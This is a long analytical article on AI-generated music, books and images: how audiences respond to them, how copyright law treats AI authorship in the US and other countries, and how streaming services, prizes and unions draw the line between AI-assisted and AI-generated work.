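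It would be easy to read these numbers as a verdict on AI music, but several other things keep them low.

The share of uploads and the share of listening aren't directly comparable, because uploads are new tracks while listening covers the whole catalog, including decades of hits. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also get few plays. A fair test would compare those songs with AI-generated ones released in the same week with as little promotion.

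Deezer also keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its users are less likely to come across them. Many of these tracks may be meant for bots to play, not for people to hear. Someone who uploads thousands of songs for bots has little reason to make them good, so the average quality of these uploads is a poor guide to what a careful musician could produce with Suno.

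Labels are probably the weakest explanation, at least on Apple Music. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Apple announced its public "Made With AI" label only in August 2026. Most listeners had no label to react to when Schusser gave the April figures. Deezer has labeled AI-generated albums since June 2025, but it also stopped recommending AI tracks that year, so its figures can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of lost promotion.

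A few openly artificial acts have found large audiences. Xania Monet is an animated singer whose words come from the Mississippi poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones and whose music and voice come from Suno. Monet had 125 million streams worldwide in 2025, and the AI country act Breaking Rust had about 72.8 million, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Music streams hit 5 trillion in 2025* (2026). Monet's total was only about one in 40,000 of the year's streams, but it was far more than most human musicians ever get. An openly artificial voice therefore doesn't prevent success, though news coverage and a record deal reportedly worth millions of dollars surely helped.

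### Books, stock images and auctions

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a study by Reimers and Waldfogel in which books flagged as AI-written, based on short previews, had lower ratings and sales than other books. Shoppers did not see these flags, so the gap is more likely to reflect quality, promotion or readers' own suspicions than the effect of being told that a book was AI-written.

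The same paper finds that individual books earn less as similar titles crowd the market. This can hurt human authors even if no reader prefers AI writing. If a hundred new beekeeping guides appear and each sells three copies, the established guide may lose 300 sales even though none of the new ones sells well. A fall in human writers' income therefore doesn't show that the public values AI-generated books as much as theirs.

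Buyers of images seem to have behaved differently. *Dream machine* describes a Stanford Graduate School of Business study of an online marketplace that began to admit AI-generated images. The total supply of images rose steeply, the number of human-made images fell, and buyers chose AI-generated images over human-made ones. This may be partly because a larger selection makes it easier to find a specific image, such as a nurse on a bicycle in the snow. Purpose probably matters too. A picture for a brochure has a practical use, and in Messer's experiment, AI help hardly lowered opinions of paintings meant for sale as stock images.

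Auction prices are weaker evidence about public taste, because two determined bidders can set the price. The buyer of the Belamy portrait in 2018 paid for a work that Christie's presented as a historic first, so the price doesn't show what ordinary buyers would pay for an AI-generated picture now that anyone can make one.

### When the performer is artificial

Two controversies from 2025 show how people react when somebody presents an AI system's output as a performer.

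In September 2025, Tilly Norwood's makers presented the AI-generated character to the film industry as an actress, and actors and their union protested. YouGov conducted its film poll within days. In the poll, 53% of respondents said an AI-generated character in a live-action film would make them less interested in watching, 6% said more interested, and 26% said it would make no difference. The news may have influenced these answers, and people could not yet act on them because no feature film starring Norwood was on sale.

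TheWrap reports that a study by National Research Group, which researches audiences for film studios, also found that fully synthetic actors unsettle most Americans. Almost three in five thought it unacceptable for a studio to release a film with a script written from scratch by AI. But when asked how AI would affect their interest in various kinds of entertainment, the largest group for every kind said it would have no effect. The difference from YouGov's result may come from the questions, because "AI" in an album or podcast could mean many things, while an artificial character on screen is much more specific. The same person could also be disturbed by the idea of Norwood and watch the film anyway.

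The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, reached a million monthly listeners on Spotify before the public learned how its music was made, according to Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025). These people liked the songs enough to play them, or at least didn't object when a playlist did. They hadn't accepted AI music in any other sense, because they didn't know they were hearing it. The number is also weak evidence of loyalty, since one play in a month is enough to count as a monthly listener.

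The two cases differ mainly in what the audience knew. People heard that Norwood was artificial before they had seen a performance worth judging, so they could react only to the idea. The Velvet Sundown's listeners heard the music before they learned that AI was involved. Xania Monet's listeners could know about the AI and still choose to play the songs, which would make Monet a better test than either if Jones's lyrics didn't make the work partly human. Anyone moved by the lyrics may be responding to Jones.

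### Why answers and choices differ

The gap between stated and actual preference seems to shrink as the question gets closer to a purchase. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. Among Abel and Johnson's participants, who were asked about one story they had just read, 36.6% said so. When those participants offered real money, the label made no detectable difference. The samples and questions differ too much to compare exactly, but the order would fit with people answering general questions according to their principles and specific ones according to their tastes.

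Abel and Johnson cite earlier research showing that people overstate what they would pay for many goods when the question is hypothetical. People can say they would pay extra for a novel by a human without spending anything, and the answer makes a good impression. Still, people who don't buy what they say they would aren't necessarily insincere. Someone may believe that society should protect human musicians but doubt that skipping one AI song will help, just as a person can support higher fuel taxes and keep driving.

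Many people also can't act on their preferences, because they don't know what they are hearing. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users didn't think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's internal data show that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. At least 31% would be mistaken if both figures described the same people, but the survey covered users of all services in eight countries, while the internal data covered only people switching to Deezer. The 57% figure also relies on Deezer's detector, and one wrongly flagged track in a large library is enough to count someone as having AI-generated music. Even so, many listeners probably have AI-generated songs that they would disapprove of if they knew.

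Data on filtering will soon allow a more direct comparison of what listeners say and what they do. In 2026, 41% of streaming users told Ipsos that they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. According to *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026), Deezer planned to introduce a setting in December 2026 that removes such music from search results. It won't cover AI-assisted tracks, which are harder to detect. If far fewer than 41% of Deezer's users switch it on, part of the gap will come from users who didn't notice it, so a fair comparison would require Deezer to show everyone the choice and count the answers.

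## Who is the author in copyright law

Anyone can sell prints of an AI-generated picture, but a seller who doesn't own the copyright may be unable to stop others from selling the same picture. In the United States, copyright begins automatically when a person creates an original work in a lasting form. The owner generally has to register the work with the Copyright Office before suing someone for copying it, so the main US disputes over AI authorship began when the Office refused to register a picture.

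The Constitution lets Congress give exclusive rights to "authors", and the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship". Neither defines "author", so courts have worked out the meaning in cases involving photographs, phone books and animals.

### A photographer, a phone book and a monkey

In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), a printing company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no author. The Supreme Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and held that Sarony was the author of this picture because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, and set the light and shade. The Court did not hold that every photograph has an author. A federal appeals court later read the decision to mean that copyright protects a photograph only as far as it reflects the photographer's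 own choices, such as pose, background and lighting.

Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991) concerned the listings in a phone directory. The Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and it shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. The directory's alphabetical list of names didn't meet that standard. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could earn a copyright. Both sides in arguments about prompting can therefore cite Feist. An imaginative prompt is easily creative enough, but the effort of typing hundreds of prompts doesn't strengthen a copyright claim.

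Naruto v. Slater (2018) arose from photographs that a monkey took of itself. The appeals court held that the monkey couldn't sue under the Copyright Act, partly because the Act mentions an author's spouse and heirs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) describes the court as holding that copyright couldn't protect the photographs, but the court decided only whether the monkey could sue. The case helps rebut a claim that a machine is an author, but has little bearing on a person who uses one.

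### Thaler and the machine as author

Stephen Thaler's copyright application for "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that Thaler told the firm's lawyers he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. The case was unusually simple because there was no human contribution to argue about.

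In March 2025 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the Office's refusal. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court relied on provisions of the Act that make sense only for human authors. They assume that an author has a lifespan, a family and a nationality, which a machine does not. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The author's surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise certain rights after the author's death, and an application must give the author's nationality or place of residence.

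On the Artificial Inventor Project's website, Thaler's legal team objects that the Act has recognized corporations as authors for more than a century. Corporations, like machines, have no surviving spouses. But the court required only that a human being author the work "in the first instance". A publisher can count as the author of a book its employee wrote because a person wrote it. No person filled the employee's role in making Thaler's picture, so calling it a work for hire doesn't meet the requirement.

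The court's argument is strong as a reading of the statute, but it doesn't show that protecting machine-made works would be a bad idea. Congress could give these works a fixed copyright term and name an owner.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which left the appeals court's decision in place without endorsing it. The decision settles little for most people who use AI, since few claim to have contributed nothing. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes that the decision left open when a person who did contribute can hold the copyright.

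### The Copyright Office's test

The Copyright Office addressed that question in its January 2025 report. Under its test, a person has to control a work's expressive elements, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds and not just the idea behind them. Using AI to assist a human author, for instance to remove a crowd from a film scene, doesn't affect protection. When the system makes expressive choices itself, the Office looks at what the person contributed:

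- **Prompts:** With the technology generally available in January 2025, prompts alone didn't give users enough control to be authors of the output.
- **Human work visible in the output:** If an illustrator feeds a drawing into a generator, the illustrator keeps the copyright in whatever remains perceptible of it.
- **Selection and arrangement:** A creative arrangement of AI-generated pieces can be protected, but the pieces themselves are not.
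- **Later changes:** A person can own creative modifications to an AI-generated work, but not the material underneath.

The rule on prompts is the most disputed. The Office illustrated it with a generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture followed parts of the prompt but also contained details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and a stray human hand.

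People who sent comments to the Office mostly agreed that a simple prompt isn't enough to make the user an author. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song and then claims to have co-written it. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag thought a detailed prompt could be enough if the output reflects the user's original conception. The Authors Guild replied that unpredictable systems make it hard to connect what the user conceived with what the machine executed.

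The Copyright Office relies on earlier disputes about people who had others carry out their ideas. In Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid, a nonprofit had conceived a sculpture and given the artist detailed suggestions. The courts held that the artist was an author and that the suggestions didn't make the nonprofit one. In Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce, a man had a printer rescale and relabel a collection of maps under his specific direction. He was the author, because the printer didn't change the substance of what he had expressed. The cases differ in how much the person giving instructions left others to decide. Someone who writes a one-line prompt leaves nearly everything to the AI, and so is in the same position as the nonprofit.

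Some commenters stressed that a generator can return endless different pictures for one prompt. Midjourney users can set a "seed", a starting number that makes the program return nearly the same image each time. But repeating an image doesn't give the user control over its details, such as what a lighthouse's tower looks like.

The Office says it will monitor technological and legal developments to decide whether to revisit its conclusions, and its rule on prompts already looks dated. A user can prompt a newer model to modify or rearrange a picture, for example by moving a tower to the left and leaving everything else alone. If making the same change by hand in Photoshop would count as authorship, the Office will need a reason to treat the prompt differently. The best reason would be that the model still draws the tower in its new place and determines what fills the gap, but that reason gets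 weaker as the change gets smaller and more exact.

### A comic book and a slice of cheese

The Office had already applied most of these rules to "Zarya of the Dawn", a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. It registered the book, then learned that Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney and reopened the case. In February 2023 it went through the contributions separately:

1. Kashtanova wrote the text, so it was protected.
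2. Midjourney generated the individual images. Kashtanova had entered "hundreds or thousands" of prompts, but this didn't make them the author of the results.
3. Kashtanova chose the images and arranged them with the text in panels, so the selection and arrangement were protected.
4. Kashtanova's edits to individual images could also be protected if they were creative enough.

The Office replaced the original registration with a narrower one. Kashtanova could probably still sue someone who reprinted the comic or copied a whole page, but not someone who put a single unedited picture on a T-shirt.

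"A Single Piece of American Cheese", by Kent Keirsey, shows how a single image can qualify for copyright. Keirsey generated a picture, then repeatedly marked areas of it for the program to fill with new material, keeping the results he wanted. In January 2025 the Office registered the image for his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Under the test, his copyright rests on his choice of where each piece went and how the pieces fitted together, much as with the panels of the comic, and not on his prompts or the individual fragments. Someone who used one fragment in a different composition would probably not infringe it.

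A painter can have a better chance of copyright protection by redoing an AI-generated image by hand. Allen mentions Colleen Hoffenbacker, an artist who created images with AI and then painted them, and whose work the Copyright Office agreed to protect. He finds it absurd that protection should depend on whether an artist can reproduce an image with a brush. The test does favor people with manual skills, but Keirsey's registration shows that painting isn't the only way to meet it.

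By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it put the number in the thousands. The dispute in these cases is usually over how much of the work a person can claim, not whether using AI disqualifies the whole work.

### Jason Allen's camera argument

In September 2022, Allen applied to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", the picture he had prompted in Midjourney and retouched. The application named him as sole author and didn't mention AI. An examiner who had learned about his use of Midjourney from press coverage asked for his prompts, but he wouldn't disclose them, arguing that it would be like explaining a magic trick. The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He refused, and in September 2024 he sued.

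Allen compares his work mainly to photography. A camera produces the picture mechanically, yet the photographer is the author because they conceived and set up the shot. Allen says that he likewise had a scene in mind and used Midjourney to give it visible form. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that in his August 2025 motion he also argues that the Copyright Office is trying to "police a creator's methods".

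Allen also quotes the Copyright Act as protecting works made "with the aid of a machine or device", but he leaves out the words just before this phrase. In the full sentence, the phrase refers to machines that let people perceive or reproduce a work, such as a film projector. It doesn't define who is the author of something a machine generates.

In its answer, filed on January 16, 2026, the government accepts that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship and that an author doesn't have to physically make the work, but it denies that Allen had the control Sarony had. By Allen's own account, his prompts covered things like the subject, tone, colors, composition and era. He didn't claim to have specified the number of people, the colors of particular dresses or the position of the lights. The U.S. Copyright Office compares him to an art collector who gives a painter general directions, looks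 at several attempts and accepts one.

To show how loosely Midjourney followed instructions, the government cites a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears. In the four resulting pictures, several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. This is good evidence about short prompts but weaker evidence about Allen's, which he had refined over hundreds of attempts.

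The government adds that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Still, they affected Allen, who says he studied each result before rewriting the next prompt. That may be his best evidence of control, but the Copyright Office can't check it because he has withheld the prompts.

His complaint also describes the program inconsistently. In one passage, he says Midjourney "simply followed" his instructions. In others, he says it ignored parts of them, like a cameraman who fails to understand the director after repeated takes. The second description is more believable, and it supports the government's position.

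Allen's argument about chance is better. He points out that copyright can protect Jackson Pollock's drip paintings even though they look random. In Alfred Bell v. Catalda (1951), the court suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, the engraver can adopt the variation and copyright it. The government replies that the slip is still the engraver's own. On this view, someone may adopt the accidental results of their own work but not expression that came from elsewhere. Allen concedes something similar in his motion when he says that picking a shell on the beach may not make a person its owner.

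The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from a sentence written in 1965 by the head of the Copyright Office, who said the crucial question was whether the elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Allen concludes that a work has a human author unless a machine both conceived and executed it, while the government concludes that a human author must do both. The sentence doesn't settle the disputed case, in which a person conceives a picture and a machine executes it.

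Even if the court accepts the camera comparison, it might not give Allen copyright in the entire image. In Harney v. Sony Pictures (2013), an appeals court found that a photographer's copyright didn't cover a father and daughter's piggyback pose, their clothing or the church behind them. By the same reasoning, Allen might hold copyright in his choices of subject matter and composition, as far as they go beyond ideas, but not in every fold of the dresses. He could answer that photographers don't have to disclaim the church when they register a photograph. The government would reply that viewers know a photographer didn't build the church, but can't tell from Allen's picture which parts came from Midjourney.

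Allen filed a further reply on February 27, 2026, and the case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker. The ruling may decide less than both sides would like. Judge William J. Martinez is reviewing a decision about 2022 software on the evidence the Office had at the time, which doesn't include the prompts. He could rule against Allen solely because Allen refused to disclaim the Midjourney image. The government says that if Allen wins, the court can at most order the Office to reconsider the application.

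### Other countries

Chinese courts have ruled both for and against people claiming copyright in AI-generated images. In Li v. Liu (2023), Liu had used without permission a picture of a young woman that Li made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author because the choice of prompts and settings reflected Li's own aesthetic judgment. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because their creator couldn't document how they were made. These decisions are compatible if protection depends on proving that a person's choices shaped the result. Allen would have a better chance under that approach than in the United States, but he would probably have to show his prompts.

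Since 1988, when a computer generates a work that has no human author, United Kingdom law has treated the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. This avoids Thaler's problem by assigning ownership to a person instead of the machine. The rule is harder to apply to a prompted picture, because both the user and the company that built the system could claim to have made the arrangements. In Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games (2006), a court held that the person who devised a video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images that appeared during play. A court could distinguish prompting from playing, since a prompter is trying to make a picture. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation, partly on whether to reform or abolish the rule.

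To be protected by copyright in the European Union, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation. The EU's highest court set out this standard in Infopaq (2009) and explained in Painer (2011) that a portrait photographer can meet it through free and creative choices about the pose, lighting, framing and printing. Those are much the same choices that made Sarony an author. The standard excludes a picture made without human direction, but a person who closely directs a generator and edits its output could argue that the result reflects such choices.

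Thaler has applied to register his picture in India too. The Artificial Inventor Project lists that application as still under examination.

### Should the law protect prompted works?

Supporters of copyright for AI-generated work say it would encourage people to make and distribute more creative work, which is the purpose of copyright. Thaler's legal team makes this argument even for pictures made without human direction. But copyright can't motivate a machine, and people already make huge amounts of AI-generated work without a secure copyright, as the daily uploads to Deezer suggest. The argument is stronger for distribution. A studio might hesitate to spend millions marketing an AI-generated film that anyone could copy, although it could still own the script, the editing and other human contributions.

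Allen also argues from fairness, saying that copying has destroyed his ability to make money from his picture. He cites an Etsy listing that offered an unauthorized copy, and an Australian man who put the whole picture into his own artwork and wrote that "no theft has occurred" because Allen had never owned the rights. Under Feist, hours of work don't create a right, though it does seem harsh that someone can spend more than a hundred hours on a picture and have no say over what strangers do with it. Allen is also partly responsible for the problem, since a limited registration might have given him a claim against people who copied the finished picture, including his edits.

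Another argument is that copyright law shouldn't disadvantage new tools. Allen points out that photographers and electronic musicians faced similar suspicion, and their work is now protected. The Office replies that it applies the same rule to every tool, and would also refuse to register a patron's claim to a painting they had merely described. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that a generator is more like a painter than a camera, which is the point in dispute.

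Opponents of copyright for AI-generated work worry that a flood of such work will weaken people's incentive to create. But refusing copyright doesn't stop the flood. A business that needs an illustration may prefer a free, unowned picture to one it has to license, so human illustrators could face cheaper competition if AI images can't be copyrighted than if they can. On the other hand, companies might produce far more of these images if they could own them. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

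The Kernochan Center, a copyright research center at Columbia University, makes a more specific objection. It argues that if owning a prompt meant owning its many possible outputs, the user would come close to owning a method of making pictures, which copyright law forbids. This is a good reason not to give someone who writes the prompt "a lighthouse in a storm" rights to every image it could produce, but a weaker reason to refuse protection for one particular image. A photographer can own a photograph of a lighthouse without owning the view, so a second photographer can stand on the same cliff and own a photograph too.

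Any line between protected and unprotected work is also hard to enforce. Allen notes that examiners often can't tell whether someone used AI, and the Copyright Office learned about his use of it from the news. An applicant who doesn't disclose AI use may therefore get a broader registration than one who does. In Oliver v. Meow Wolf (2023), however, a judge invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work, so an applicant who hides the use of AI could lose the registration when they need it to sue a copier.

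## Where creative industries draw the line between assisted and generated

A copyright examiner can limit protection to the parts of a work that a person made, but a streaming service or prize jury usually has to decide whether to label the whole work, sell it or let it compete. Industry bodies have set different thresholds for these decisions. Some depend on how much of the work an AI system produced, others on which job it did, such as singing or writing, and a few on how much a person contributed. The same song can therefore count as AI-generated under one rule and as human work under another.

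### The recording industry's two labels

On July 10, 2026, eight music organizations announced two voluntary labels for recordings. The organizations included the record companies' trade bodies IFPI and RIAA, the Grammys, and SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and recording artists. Under the criteria in IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program* (2026), a track is "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or "the primary portion" of the recording's creative elements. An AI lead vocal, an AI performance on a key instrument, or music made entirely from prompts is enough to qualify. A track is "AI-Assisted" if people substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and main instruments, but AI generated some other expressive element, such as a background string part.

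In the examples, the label depends mostly on who performed, although "primary portion" sounds like a measure of quantity. An AI lead vocal puts a track in the "AI-Generated" category even if people did everything else. For now, the labels don't cover lyrics or composition, so a singer can record a song written entirely by a chatbot without needing either label. IFPI and RIAA represent companies that make recordings, which may explain this omission.

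The announcement didn't say who would check the labels or what the penalty would be for a false one. Three days later, no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt them, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support* (2026). But DW reports that ARIA, Australia's recording industry association, uses the labels' distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated music to keep AI-generated tracks out of the official charts, starting with the chart dated August 31. AI-assisted tracks can stay if they are substantially human-made and nobody seems to be manipulating their streams.

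### What streaming services count as AI music

YouTube Music announced its own AI label on October 14, 2026. Li (2026) reported in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* that it applies to songs "created primarily using generative AI", for example when a model creates the composition and vocals. This example doesn't make clear whether the label would apply to a song with a human composition and an AI voice. The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music* adds that YouTube identifies the songs using its own technology and information from its music partners.

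Apple Music has a lower threshold. Record companies and distributors must tag any track, composition, artwork or video if AI created "a material portion" of it, and Apple said in an August memo that listeners would see the tags as "Made With AI" labels later in the year. The composition tag covers lyrics written by a chatbot, which the industry labels leave out. But Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks* notes that Apple doesn't run its own detection for these labels. When Apple introduced the tags in March, it left its partners to decide what qualifies as AI content, according to 9to5Mac. The August memo set no penalty for leaving a tag off.

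Spotify labels individual roles on a track rather than the whole track. A distributor can send an AI credit for the lyricist, vocalist, instrumentalist or producer if AI fully generated that contribution. When a person and AI both contributed to the same role, Spotify tells artists to credit each separately. The credits are optional, still in a trial phase and visible only in the mobile app. Spotify warns listeners in *AI Credits* that a song without such a credit may still contain AI work. DistroKid, which delivers recordings to Spotify and Apple Music, asks musicians to credit AI-generated vocals, lyrics and melodies, but not pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing.

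Spotify introduced an "AI Persona" badge in September 2026, and its staff can overrule the artist on whether it applies. The badge concerns the name and pictures on a profile, not the music. A human singer whose profile shows a photorealistic AI-generated face instead of their own could receive it, while someone who releases fully generated songs under their own name and photograph would not. Spotify leaves AI personas out of its recommendations by default, although artists can appeal. Separately, Spotify allows cloning a real singer's voice only if that singer has agreed.

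Tidal and Bandcamp ban some AI music. Tidal told 404 Media that its policy covers "wholly AI-generated" songs, in which generative AI made every component. Since July 15 it has labeled these tracks and paid no royalties on them, but listeners can still play them. On December 9 it will start removing them and rejecting new ones, according to GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026). MacRumors' *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels* (2026) reports that about 29 million tracks will be deleted.

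In January 2026, Bandcamp, which sells music directly to fans, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI". It asks users to report tracks they suspect are AI-made and, according to the policy quoted in TechRadar, reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion". A song with a single human component can stay on Tidal, but Bandcamp may still ban it.

### Prizes for people

The Grammys require a minimum human contribution but don't limit how much AI an entry can use. Under the Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), human authorship must be "meaningful and more than de minimis", or more than trivial, and relevant to the category. A songwriting entry needs human authorship in the music or lyrics, and a performance entry needs it in the performance. Whoever prompted the AI parts can't be nominated for them. The Academy decides all this at its own discretion,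 and can demand more information, disqualify an entry, or take back an award if the entry broke the rules.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced stricter rules for acting and writing in May 2026, ahead of the Oscars in March 2027. According to Film Information's *AI Actors, Writers Ineligible for Oscars* (2026), acting roles must appear in the film's legal billing and be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be "human-authored". The AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood could therefore appear in an Oscar-winning film but would not be eligible for an acting award.

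In other categories, AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, in the wording quoted by The Slop, and voters consider how central a person was to the creative authorship. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) stresses that the Academy has not banned AI. The Academy draws the line roughly where YouGov's respondents do, with effects on one side and writing and acting on the other.

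"Human-authored" is harder to apply than "performed by humans". A writer might take a plot from a chatbot, or rewrite an AI draft until little of it remains, and the phrase alone doesn't settle either case. The Next Web reports that producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin", and that the Academy can ask for more information about how a film used AI. If so, the Oscars also depend on a declaration, though a producer would be embarrassed if it were exposed as false.

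### Union contracts

Unions care less about whether a work deserves to be called art than about who gets paid and credited for it. Under their contracts, an AI system that does a performer's job does not count as a performer.

SAG-AFTRA's agreement with record labels, which runs to the end of 2026, covers "purely synthetic" voices. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025) explains that a label using one must pay streaming royalties into a fund for performers "as though a human performer had voiced the track". If the label licenses the track for another medium, such as a film, it must notify the union and negotiate over payment. These terms reduce what a label saves by replacing a singer, but they bind only the labels that signed.

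In film and television, SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica. A studio that wanted a synthetic performer in place of a human one had to notify the union and bargain over it. On May 2, 2026, the union and the studios reached a new tentative deal that focuses on closing loopholes in the AI protections, according to FeedBagel's *Oscars Require Human Performers and Writers for Acting and Screenplay Awards*.

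Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which ran until May 2026, an AI system was not a writer and its output was not literary material. A studio had to tell writers if it gave them AI-generated text to work from, and couldn't require them to use AI. Because an AI draft didn't count as an earlier writer's script, a writer hired to rewrite it didn't have to share the credit. This protected the writer's pay, but it could also make a human the sole credited author of a script that began as AI output. The Academy could reasonably ask whether such a script is "human-authored".

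### Books and games

Under the Kindle Direct Publishing guidelines it introduced in September 2023, Amazon classifies text, images and translations as AI-generated if an AI tool created them, even if a person edited them heavily. A book is AI-assisted if the author wrote it and used AI to refine it or to brainstorm. Authors must declare AI-generated material to Amazon but not AI assistance, and Amazon can remove books that break its rules. When Amazon introduced the requirement, it didn't show these declarations to shoppers.

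Two novels with the same number of AI-written phrases could fall on opposite sides of the line between assisted and generated if a chatbot drafted one and polished a person's draft of the other.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, began certifying books as "Human Authored" in January 2025. The author must have written the text but may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. The Guild relies on a signed agreement, not an inspection of the manuscript. Because the Guild owns the certification mark, it can act against anyone who uses the mark falsely.

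Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, has required developers since January 2024 to declare AI content in their games. It separates material made with AI during development from material that AI generates while someone plays, and shows the disclosures on the game's store page. A revision in January 2026 clarified that the rule focuses on what players see and hear, not on tools that help programmers work faster. Valve sets no minimum share of AI content for disclosure.

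### One song under the different rules

Suppose a songwriter writes the words and tune of a song and plays the guitar. An AI system sings it in a voice that doesn't imitate anyone, and she mixes the recording with the help of an AI tool. She releases it under her own name and photograph.

| Rule | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recording industry's labels | "AI-Generated" | AI sings the lead vocal |
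| Australian charts | Excluded | ARIA uses the same distinction |
| YouTube Music | Unclear | AI made the vocals but not the composition |
| Apple Music | AI tag on the track, none on the composition | The lead vocal is a material portion of the recording |
| Spotify | Optional AI credit for the vocalist, no AI Persona badge | AI filled one role, and the profile shows a real person |
| Tidal | Stays available | People made some components |
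| Bandcamp | At risk of removal | A lead vocal may be a "substantial part" |
| Grammy for songwriting | Eligible | She wrote the words and tune |
| Grammy for a vocal performance | Ineligible | Nobody sang |
| SAG-AFTRA's recording contract | Payment into the performers' fund | Applies only if a label that signed the contract makes the track |

The AI-assisted mixing probably changes none of these results. DistroKid exempts it explicitly, and the other rules are mostly about performances and songs.

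The songwriter could win a Grammy for a song whose recording carries an "AI-Generated" label that the Grammys endorsed. This is consistent, since the prize is for the song and the label describes the recording. But a listener who sees only the label could easily conclude that she wrote nothing. They would learn more from Spotify's credit for a single role, if she chose to add it.

The results nearly reverse if a chatbot writes the words and tune and she sings them. The recording needs no industry label, but Apple requires a tag on the composition. She could compete for a performance Grammy but not for a songwriting one.

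If a songwriter writes only the lyrics and a generator makes all the music, as with Xania Monet's songs, YouTube's label clearly applies. It is less certain how Tidal would treat the track. Human lyrics should exempt the track from Tidal's policy if they count as a component, but software that analyzes sound can't identify who wrote the words.

### What detectors and studio files can establish

Most of these rules depend on creators telling the truth about their own work. Many seem willing to, since Spotify receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day. But Spotify can't count the people who should have sent a credit and didn't, so that figure doesn't show how complete the disclosures are.

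Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the AI music company HeartMuLa, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that human-made labels will become less trustworthy as they become more valuable, because more people will have a reason to claim them falsely. She proposes that distributors ask detailed questions at upload and make the answers part of the contract, so that anyone who lies could lose their account. This would make lying riskier, but someone would still have to discover the lie.

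Detection software can catch some AI-generated tracks. Deezer says the detector it launched in June 2026 is 99.8% accurate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). That single figure doesn't distinguish AI tracks the detector misses from human tracks it wrongly flags, and even a low rate of false alarms matters when a service screens so many uploads. Tidal has flagged 43% of recent uploads and expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day, MacRumors reports, which implies about 110,000 unflagged tracks a day. If Tidal's detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of human recordings, it would reject roughly 220 of them daily. Tidal uses a different detector from Deezer's, so its real error rate could be higher or lower.

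A mistake also does more harm now than before the ban, when a musician whom Tidal wrongly flagged lost royalties on the track but kept it online.

Tidal explains in its *AI Policy* that it acts only on wholly AI-generated music, partly because detection is limited and can produce false positives. It plans to include "substantially" AI-generated music as detectors improve. Better detectors might identify a synthetic voice over a real guitar, but they still couldn't establish whether the songwriter had rejected a hundred versions of that voice or kept the first. Bandcamp's broader ban is harder to enforce, and the law firm CMS notes that it seems to rely on users' reports and manual review. Listeners often can't tell AI music from human music, so those reports will contain many mistakes.

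Information embedded in a file can be better evidence than a guess from its sound or appearance. YouTube has automatically labeled photorealistic AI video since May 2026, and creators can usually correct a label they think is wrong. YouTube says they can't if its own AI tools made the video or if C2PA metadata shows that AI generated all of it. C2PA is a technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno promised in August to add watermarks and fingerprints to help identify its music, and that European rules gave it until December 2 to mark its output. These marks can show that a particular system produced the audio, but their absence proves little because people can strip metadata from a file or use a generator that adds no marks.

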